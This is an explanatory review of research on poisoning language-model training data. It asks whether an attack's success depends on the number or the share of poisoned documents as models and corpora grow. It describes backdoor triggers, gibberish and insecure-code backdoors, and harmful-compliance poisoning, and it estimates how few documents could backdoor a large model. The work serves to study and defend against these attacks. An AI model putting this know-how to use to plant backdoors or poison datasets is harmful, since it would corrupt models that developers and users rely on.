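# Whether data poisoning depends on the proportion or the number of poisoned examples as models and datasets grow

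## What would it mean for the number, or the proportion, of poisoned examples to decide an attack?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants harmful examples in the data that a machine-learning model learns from. The developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model behaves in a way the attacker chose. The idea is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes early work against spam filters, in which the attacker fed the filter spam padded with words from legitimate mail until it began to block real messages. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the subject more important because their developers gather text in bulk from the public web, where anyone can publish.

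An attacker will normally control only a small part of that text, which can be measured as the number of poisoned documents (the poison count, N) or as their share of all the training data (the poison rate, ε). For a single model, the choice of measure hardly matters, because anyone who knows the size of the corpus can convert one to the other. It matters when a developer trains a larger model on a larger corpus. If an attack's success depends on the poison rate, the attacker needs more poisoned documents as the developer adds clean ones. If it depends on the poison count, adding clean documents gives no protection, and a handful of pages that could corrupt a small model could also corrupt a huge one.

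### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about three quarters of an English word on average), and learns to predict the next token. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly the units in the network affect one another. Models in common use have from about a billion parameters to a trillion or more.

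Models are trained in gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. The result is the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true tokens low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves the parameters slightly that way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used batches of 1.5 to 3 million tokens to train the model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to several hundred thousand steps.

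A poisoned document directly affects the model only in training steps whose batches contain it. If 250 poisoned documents each appeared once in a training run as long as Chinchilla's, at most 250 steps would include one, and the rest would be clean. Dilution is any weakening of the poison's effect that those clean steps cause. Some developers train on the same corpus several times, which repeats each poisoned document, so the number of exposures can differ from the number of documents.

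Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Poisoning experiments also measure the perplexity of a model's own output. Random strings of tokens have higher perplexity than fluent text, so a sharp rise is a sign that the model has begun to write gibberish. The AI developer Anthropic used this test in experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute because it works on a model that has completed only its first stage of training.

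That first stage is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining exposes a model to huge and varied data for weeks or months, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. An attacker can target any of these stages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also use material from many people, some of whom could be hostile.

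The data volume (D) of a pretraining run is a number of tokens, but researchers usually count examples for fine-tuning, so a poison rate can be ambiguous. A fine-tuning set with 100 poisoned examples out of 10,000 has a poison rate of 1% by examples, but nearly 2% by tokens if the poisoned examples are twice as long as the rest.

### Backdoors, and poisoning without a trigger

Most experiments on the scaling question concern backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. A classifier trained on doctored pictures put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. For a language model, the trigger is typically a word or phrase, and the behaviour might be gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request the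 model would otherwise refuse. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the evaluators do not know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

Experimenters usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The attacker also wants the behaviour to be absent when the trigger is absent. If the planted behaviour is writing gibberish, a model that answered everything with gibberish would score 100%, but nobody would release it. Experimenters therefore also check that the behaviour does not appear on inputs with no trigger, and sometimes on inputs with a near-copy of the trigger.

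ASR normally climbs as the poison count rises, often steeply. The threshold count (N*) is the smallest count at which ASR reaches a level the experimenter chooses, so two teams that choose 50% and 95% can report different thresholds for the same attack. Experiments that measure how N* changes with scale therefore have to keep that level fixed, along with the planted behaviour and the training recipe.

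Untriggered poisoning is meant to change what the model does on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into availability poisoning, which degrades the model's performance overall, and targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. Training a model to repeat a false claim about a particular medicine would be targeted poisoning. There is reason to expect clean data to matter more here than for backdoors, because a large corpus may hold thousands of accurate pages about the medicine but hardly any that contain a rare trigger phrase. Vassilev and colleagues also note that mislabeling training examples, a simple availability attack, may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. Evidence about backdoors therefore does not necessarily apply to untriggered poisoning.

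### Why larger models come with larger corpora

The dispute matters because developers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They do this because of scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data it is trained on.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size (P) and in data volume, so long as the other is not the bottleneck. This means that each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for parameters and, based on the exponent they fitted, about 0.94 for tokens. Larger models were also more sample-efficient, meaning that they reached a given loss after seeing fewer tokens. A model that learns more from each example may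 also learn more from each poisoned example.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on size. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind's predecessor DeepMind, trained over 400 models and came to a different answer. They fitted the loss with the formula

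L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

in which E is the loss that even a perfect model would suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third the penalty for too little data. Minimising L for a fixed amount of compute gives the best split between the two, and it came out close to even: for every doubling of model size, double the tokens as well. Tenfold compute then means roughly three times the parameters and three times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues put the gap down partly to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed training length and learning-rate schedule for all their models. The loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss at the end of a run planned to be that short, so training on less data looked less effective than it is, and this contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than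 data.

They estimated that the best data volume was 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. This led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and training that follows it is called "compute-optimal" (or "Chinchilla-optimal"). They tested their estimates by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute on 300 billion tokens. The figure of 20 is less certain than the principle that data should grow in proportion to model size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt at replication, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on other data. But the ratio in the second study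 also stayed steady as compute grew, so the best data volume still rose in step with model size.

Released models have since gone far beyond it. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, so a developer who expects many users has good reason to keep the model small and go on training it long after the compute-optimal point, a practice known as overtraining. Olmo 3 7B, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), or about 860 per parameter. Llama 3 8B, released by Meta in 2024, had 15 trillion, which is about 1,900 per parameter. These are not freaks. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 base models whose developers had disclosed both numbers. Among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, some fifty times the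 compute-optimal ratio; between 10 and 100 billion it was 210. (Both medians are for dense models, those that use all their parameters on every token.)

The ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to state for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, at 15.5 tokens per parameter counting all trillion parameters, and at 484 counting only those active on a given token. The most advanced closed models often have no public figure.

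### Two rules and what they predict

The proportion rule holds that an attack succeeds once poison makes up a certain share of the training data, whatever the total:

N* = εD

with ε constant. (If D is in tokens, the right-hand side is a number of poisoned tokens, and dividing by the length of a poisoned document gives a number of documents.) The intuition behind it is easy to state. Training lowers the average loss over the corpus, and poison with a share of ε has a weight of ε in that average. Add clean text and the weight shrinks, and with it the pressure on the model to learn the planted behaviour. For years researchers built the rule into their experiments without much argument. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on pretraining in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data regardless of the model's size.

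Under the count rule, N* is constant. An attack requires a fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much unrelated text the model trains on. Souly and colleagues argue for a version of this rule based on experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they trained between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

The table applies both rules to three corpora. The calculations use 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in those experiments, and all rates are shares of tokens. The first two corpora are compute-optimal for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the third is the size of Llama 3's training corpus.

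| Training corpus | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | Rate that 250 documents (420,000 tokens) amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

In the last row of the middle column, the attacker has to get 15 billion tokens of poison into the corpus, which is more than the entire training set in the first row. A campaign on that scale would be expensive and hard to hide. One person could prepare the attack in the right-hand column in an afternoon, and the poison would make up about one token in 36 million.

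What each rule implies for the safety of larger models depends partly on what the attacker controls. If an attacker can place a fixed number of pages on the web, the proportion rule implies that they become less dangerous as the corpus grows, so the largest models are the safest. Under the count rule, a larger corpus gives no protection against them. Other attackers control a fixed share of what developers collect, for example through a popular site whose pages always make up the same fraction of a crawl. Corpus growth doesn't affect these attackers under the proportion rule, but it helps them considerably under the count rule, because the same share then contains many more documents than the threshold.

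Vassilev and colleagues observe that the need for data pushes developers towards more, and more varied, sources, which gives attackers more places to insert poisoned examples. If the proportion of poisoned examples decides an attack, the attacker also needs more of them as the dataset grows, which counteracts the easier access. If the number decides it, the attacker needs no more than before, and Souly and colleagues conclude from this that attacks get easier as models scale up.

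### A form that covers both

Nothing obliges the truth to be either of these. A more general form lets the threshold depend on data volume and model size separately:

N* ∝ D^b · P^(−a)

The exponent b measures dilution. Doubling the clean data multiplies the threshold by 2^b, so clean data dilutes the poison fully when b = 1 and not at all when b = 0. When b = 0.5, the attacker needs about 41% more poisoned documents for each doubling. The exponent a measures how much more readily a larger model picks up the planted behaviour. The formula becomes the proportion rule when b = 1 and a = 0, and the count rule when both are zero. For any b between 0 and 1, at a fixed model size, the threshold count rises with the corpus while the threshold rate falls, so looking only at the count could seem to support the proportion rule, and looking only at the rate could seem to support the count rule.

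In compute-optimal training D is about 20 times P, so the two grow together and the formula reduces to N* ∝ D^(b−a). Experiments that scale models this way can therefore reveal only the difference between the exponents. A flat threshold could mean that neither data nor model size matters, or that both matter but cancel out, with extra clean text weakening the poison as fast as extra parameters make the model quicker to learn it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models see more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but are also more sample-efficient. Telling these explanations apart requires varying the amount of data while holding model size fixed, or the reverse.

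The difference would show most in overtrained models, whose data has grown without a matching growth in parameters. Suppose that 250 documents are just enough to plant a backdoor in a model of 8 billion parameters trained on its compute-optimal 160 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 94 times as much data. For a model trained on that much data, the threshold is still 250 documents if b is 0, but about 2,400 if b is 0.5 and about 23,400 if b is 1. All three values of b fit a flat line on the compute-optimal ladder if a equals b. Even the highest threshold is under 0.0003% of the tokens, far below the 0.1% that earlier experiments assumed. But the attacker would need nearly a hundred times as many documents if b is 1 as if b is 0, so the value of b matters for attacks on the small, heavily trained models that many people download and run.

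## What did earlier experiments find when datasets or models grew?

Between 2020 and 2024, several teams varied the amount of data or the size of the model separately, which is necessary to measure the exponents b and a. They worked mostly on image classifiers and fine-tuned language models. Training these repeatedly takes far less compute than repeatedly pretraining a language model.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) described the percentage of the training data that an attacker can modify as "the standard budget measure in the poisoning literature". This measure caused no problems while everyone used the same few datasets. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, always has 50,000 training images, so 1% of it is always 500 images. But using percentages to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes is sound only if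 an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than the number.

The convention also made attacks on very large datasets look impractical. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) noted that earlier backdoor attacks using correctly labelled images had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. They called it unrealistic to poison CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, at the rates those attacks required, because an attacker would have to modify a million images in its training set.

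### Growing the dataset at a constant percentage

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned images is enough to describe the size of an attack. They ran four published attacks on image classifiers, poisoning 1% of the images each time as the dataset grew from 500 images (5 poisoned) to the full 50,000 (500 poisoned). Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger. Each tries to make the classifier mislabel one particular image by adding training images that the network represents internally in a similar way. The other two are backdoor attacks, which are meant to make the classifier mislabel any image that carries a small patch as a trigger.

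If success depended only on the proportion, every column of this table would be flat.

| Training images (poisons) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5) | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 2,500 (25) | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 10,000 (100) | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 30,000 (300) | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 50,000 (500) | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

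The standard errors are mostly between 5 and 7 percentage points, so the large changes are not noise. With the poisoned share fixed at 1%, the clean-label backdoor went from almost never working to almost always working as the dataset grew, while the convex polytope attack became less successful. The ranking of the attacks also depends on dataset size. Convex polytope beat feature collision by 54 points on the smallest set and lost to it by 52 on the largest. Someone who reads only that an attack "works at 1%" therefore can't tell whether it would work at 1% of a different dataset, or whether it is better than an attack tested by another team.

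The count rule also fails for the convex polytope attack, since 500 poisons did much worse than 5. At a constant poisoning rate, the number of poisons grows in proportion to the dataset. If the number needed, N*, scales with dataset size D as N* ∝ D^b, success should therefore rise when b is below 1 and fall when b is above 1. The fall in success suggests that the number of poisons needed for this attack grew faster than the dataset.

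That reading needs care, because a bigger dataset changes more than the amount of clean data. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the network for the clean-label backdoor from scratch, and a network that has seen only 500 images has learned very little. They also gave each attack the network and training procedure from its original publication. So they repeated the experiment with the same set-up for all four attacks, taking a network already trained on other images and training only its last layer on the poisoned data. In this version, neither backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time at any dataset size. Feature collision's success rate varied between 10% and 23% once there were ten or more poisons. Convex polytope's rose to 33% with 25 poisons and then fell to 4% with 500.

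Another experiment in the same set-up varied the number of poisons in a dataset of constant size, and comparing the two experiments directly tests the count rule. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time in a dataset of 2,500 images but only 14% of the time in one of 25,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 49% to 2%. The extra clean images therefore made both attacks much less successful. The proportion rule is a fair approximation for feature collision, because poisoning 1% of the images gave 22% success at 2,500 images and 14% at 25,000, a gap that could be chance. Both attacks try to move a single image into the wrong class without a trigger, and the clean data contains many ordinary images of the classes involved.

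Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, also compared equal percentages at different dataset sizes, using untriggered poison meant to push a classifier's answers towards one class. They retrained a network with a normal error rate of about 19% on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 images. With 10% of the images poisoned, the error rate was 19%, 24% and 36% respectively. With 50% poisoned, it was 22%, 70% and 55%, so the poison did the most damage in the middle-sized set. A simpler attack that only flipped labels always did more damage on larger sets.

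Training time probably explains part of this. Zhao and Lao trained on each set for 20 passes in batches of 128, which by this reference's arithmetic means 20 gradient steps for 100 images and 160 for 1,000. If the percentage and number of passes stay constant, a larger dataset gives the model more steps on poison as well as more poisoned images. Such experiments can show that the percentage alone is not enough to predict the effect of poisoning, but they can't easily show what measure should replace it.

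### Holding the count constant in image-text models

Carlini and Terzis instead fixed the number of poisoned examples and let the dataset grow. They trained CLIP-type models, which consist of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together.

Their first attack used no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset, it succeeded 40% of the time. They then tried a dataset of 15 million pairs and wrote that it wasn't much harder to poison, citing a 20% success rate with 15 poisoned pairs. But the poison rate was one pair in a million in both cases. The success rate should have stayed the same if it depended on the proportion of poisoned pairs,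 and stayed the same or risen if it depended on the number, but it halved. The gap may be partly chance, since the two datasets contain different images and each figure comes from 32 trained models, but these results don't show that the attack works as well when clean data is added.

The better-known result concerns their backdoor. Measuring its success rate directly took 32 models for every configuration, so for the scaling tests they used a measure that needed only eight models per data point. This measure is how much more similar the embeddings of two images with the trigger patch are than those of two random images, roughly in standard deviations. A high score means the model has learned to treat the patch as a strong sign that images belong together.

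With 300 poisoned examples, the score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million examples, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the score was just as high up to about a million examples, then dropped at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggested that once the number of poisoned examples passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

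This was early and striking evidence against assuming that an attacker needs a fixed percentage. It is weaker evidence for the count rule than it looks, because the two curves cover different ranges of poison rate. The runs with 300 poisons never went below 0.01%, and the attack with 75 poisons weakened only below that rate. A cutoff at about 0.005% of examples would fit every point on both curves, and 300 poisons would then begin to fail beyond 6 million examples, twice the size of the largest dataset in this test. Any dilution exponent b above 0 and up to 1 would also fit. The drop with 75 poisons rules out b = 0 for this attack, at least near the threshold. Far above the threshold, an attack can look immune to dilution because it has more strength than it needs.

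Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million parameters, the score varied widely between runs, with 5.4 in one and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger model was therefore easier to poison and the result more predictable, which matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt at a training run.

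### Larger language models on the same data

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which suggests that they should also need fewer poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this on Tk-Instruct, a family of models fine-tuned to follow written instructions. They put 100 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of roughly 5,000, or about 2%, and trained models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The poisoned examples trained the models to treat a certain name as a sign of approval. Wan and colleagues then inserted the name into hostile or negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often the models classified the texts as positive.

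The 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake more than twice as often as the 770-million one. Its error rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for a further increase in the 11-billion model. The larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate, which is consistent with greater sample efficiency. The number of exposures matters as well as the number of examples. The attack on the 3-billion model succeeded 21% of the time after two passes through the data and 93% after ten.

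By contrast, a second attack did less damage to the larger model. It was meant to ruin the model's answers on any task whenever the trigger phrase appeared. Performance dropped by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 in the 11-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues had trained the models to answer by repeating the trigger phrase, but the models often produced a single character or nothing at all. The damage may therefore have been closer to a breakdown than to a learned behaviour, and a larger model may be better at avoiding a breakdown for the same reason that it is better at learning.

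Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (0 to 100 examples) were poisoned. They used three kinds of poison. The first taught models to comply with harmful requests and the second taught them hostility towards a politician, both without a trigger. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain date.

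For each model they scored the bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning and took the difference, which they called the learned score. They then fitted a regression of the form

learned score = (constant for the model series) + (constant for the poison rate) + β · log P

in which P is the number of parameters. The two sets of constants absorb whatever makes one series generally more vulnerable than another, or one rate more damaging than another. The slope β therefore comes from comparing larger and smaller models of the same series at the same rate, and a positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

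| Poison | β after five passes | Standard error | p-value | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Hostility towards a politician | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The last column is this report's own conversion, which assumes a natural logarithm. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to 1, so these are moderate effects. On the first measure, a tenfold increase in model size would raise the score by 0.15. The trend is clear for the two kinds of poison without a trigger but uncertain for the backdoor, the kind most later scaling experiments studied.

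Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series tends to look more extreme than it is. They corrected for this by pulling each series' estimate towards the average of all eight. The corrected slope after five passes was still negative for all three kinds of poison, and the probability that it was truly below zero was 96% for harmful requests, over 99.9% for political hostility, and 64% for the backdoor.

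Without Gemma-2, the general trend becomes statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after nearly every pass, but excluding the only contrary series makes the trend easier to confirm. Bowen and colleagues mention two possible explanations for Gemma-2's result. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, may have changed how the Gemma-2 models respond to poison. Or the 2-billion-parameter model may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger Gemma-2 models look robust by comparison. They did find it more vulnerable than other models of about that size.

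They also tested whether the effect of model size weakens at lower poison rates, by adding a term that multiplies the logarithm of model size by the logarithm of the poison rate. For harmful requests, the effect was weaker at low rates after one pass through the data, but this difference vanished with further training. For political hostility, the effect was stronger at low rates after three or more passes. For the backdoor, they detected no difference. However, the lowest rate tested was 0.5% of examples, which is hundreds or thousands of times higher than a lone attacker could expect to reach in pretraining data.

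The simplest explanation for the overall trend is that larger models are more sample-efficient, but Bowen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might also remove safety training more easily from larger models. To separate the two explanations, they propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. If it is equally strong for both, larger models are just better learners. If it is stronger for harmful behaviour, part of the trend comes from the loss of safety training, and that part would be weak evidence about a backdoor that produces, say, gibberish.

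### Does the trend hold elsewhere?

The broadest challenge to it came from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which poisoned a different stage of training, called preference learning. In this stage, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the one that people preferred. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models with two backdoor attacks. In content injection, which poisoned 3% of the preference data, the trigger makes the model mention a particular company, person or topic. In alignment deterioration, which poisoned 5%, the trigger makes the answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness.

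They concluded that the effect of model size was mixed and differed between model series. The table gives their average results for the smallest and largest model in each series. The first measure is the increase in the percentage of answers that mention the target, and the second is the drop in the rating given by a separate scoring model.

| Series | Parameters | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
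|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 billion | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 billion | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 billion | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 billion | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 billion | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 billion | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

The content injection results are mixed. Three series became more vulnerable with size and three became less so. Even in Qwen-2.5 the rise was not steady, since the 14-billion model scored 78.3, well above the 32-billion one. But alignment deterioration increased with size in all six series, including Gemma-2. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because a larger model that gives better answers before poisoning has more room to get worse. Even so, the alignment deterioration results are closer to Bowen and colleagues' result than the summary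 "mixed" suggests, and they make Gemma-2 look less generally resistant to poisoning.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% of the preference data and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with the rate. For Llama-3 8B and one of the targets, the fitted line was log f = 143r − 7.4, where f is the share of answers that mention the target and r is the poison rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. On this line, a 1% poison rate would raise the frequency from 0.06% to only about 0.25% of answers, and most of the increase comes above 3%. This is a milder effect than Fu and colleagues suggested when they concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. Because the dataset size was fixed, the frequency could equally well depend on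 the number of poisoned examples.

Later work has mostly supported the trend. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoning pretraining data so that a model learns secret sequences, which a statistical test can later detect. Among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the test gave its strongest results on the largest. But poison made with the help of a larger model also worked better on the smallest one, so the quality of the poison may explain some of the larger models' apparent sensitivity. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found higher attack success in larger models, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, when all of them trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison.

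The claim that larger models tend to learn poison from fewer examples is thus well supported, though there are exceptions and most of the evidence is indirect. Wan et al., Bowen et al. and Fu et al. mainly compared how strongly models of different sizes responded to the same dose, and did not search for the smallest dose that would produce the same response in each. A stronger response normally means that a smaller dose would have been enough, but these experiments didn't measure how much smaller, so they don't give a value for the exponent a.

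### Growing one thing at a time

None of these experiments enlarged the model and the data together, as developers normally do. Schwarzschild et al., and Zhao and Lao, changed the size of the dataset. Wan et al., Bowen et al. and Fu et al. changed the size of the model. In their size comparisons, a fixed number of poisoned examples was also a fixed proportion, so the results can't show which one matters. Carlini and Terzis changed both the model and the dataset, but separately. Souly et al. make the same criticism of earlier work on pretraining, in which models of every size were trained on the same number of tokens.

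The earlier results cannot be combined to show whether the proportion or the number of poisoned examples matters when models and datasets grow together, because the experiments used different attacks, training methods and measures of success. The clearest evidence of dilution comes from attacks on single images without a trigger, while the clearest evidence about model size comes from language models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Extra clean data weakened several of the attacks, sometimes drastically, and extra parameters strengthened most of them, so the results create opposing expectations about what happens when both increase.

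## What happens when the number of poisoned documents is fixed while model and corpus grow?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, which earlier work had not done. Anthropic called their study the largest investigation of data poisoning to date.

### Seventy-two models and one backdoor

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 21.7-fold increase. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They repeated every run with three random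 seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values. This gave a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. An attacker could use it to make a model useless on pages that contain the trigger, but Anthropic describes it as low-stakes.

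Many behaviours that are more worrying can't be tested until after post-training. One example is a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it will continue a harmful prompt with harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. The experimenters would have had to post-train each model to tell whether the attack had worked. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so they could test each model at regular intervals and see when the backdoor formed. Those intermediate results are more informative than the final ones.

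For each test they had the model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, both with the trigger appended and without it. They then measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity per token of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by then. Unlike an attack success rate, this measure doesn't show what share of the continuations were garbled. An average rise of 200 could mean that all of them were fairly garbled, or that some were pure noise and others were fine. But it does separate models that have learned the backdoor from models that haven't, and perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout.

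### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, four times the threshold for success. With 500, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for the four compute-optimal models.

In the 250-document runs, the training data contained one poisoned document per 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about one per billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had depended on this rate, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the larger model as effectively as the smaller one.

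The failures rule out a fixed threshold rate even more directly. In the smallest corpus, of 6 billion tokens, 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens, and the attack failed. In the largest corpus, 250 documents made up only 0.00016%, about a seventeenth of that share, and the attack succeeded. The pure proportion rule also fails for this backdoor when the model size stays the same, so that a larger model can't be making up for the extra data. For the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 documents in 6 billion tokens but succeeded with 250 documents in 24 billion tokens, where they made up only 0.0018%.

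The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so a model halfway through its run had been trained on about half of them, however large its corpus. The table shows how far through training perplexity began to climb in the 250-document runs, as read from Anthropic's charts. The last column multiplies that fraction by 250 to estimate how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on by then.

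| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of training completed when the climb began | Poisoned documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 75% | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 45% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 |

The readings may well be off by 25 documents either way, because when Anthropic plots the same runs against the number of poisoned documents seen, the curves for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models seem to start climbing at 100 to 125. In the 500-document runs, the curves for all four models are hard to tell apart. They stay near zero for the first 20–25% of training, by which time the models have seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then rise steeply.

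The curves also show that 250, the middle of the three counts Souly and colleagues tried, is not itself the threshold. The larger models began to learn the backdoor after between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, so their threshold may be much closer to 100 than to 250, and their 100-document runs may have ended just short of it. For the 600-million-parameter model, 250 was enough by a narrower margin. Its curve was the last to start climbing and rose by about 240, the smallest rise of the four.

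### How much growth could three counts hide?

With only three counts tested, the threshold N* could have varied considerably between models without changing any final result. If N* were just above 100 for the 600-million-parameter model and just below 250 for the 13-billion-parameter one, the attack would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250 in every run.

Since N* ∝ D^(b−a) in compute-optimal training, a 2.5-fold rise in the threshold over a 21.7-fold rise in data gives

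b − a = ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

which means about 23% more poisoned documents for each doubling of the corpus. Extended to 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's corpus, this gives

N* ≈ 250 × (15,000 / 260)^0.30 ≈ 840

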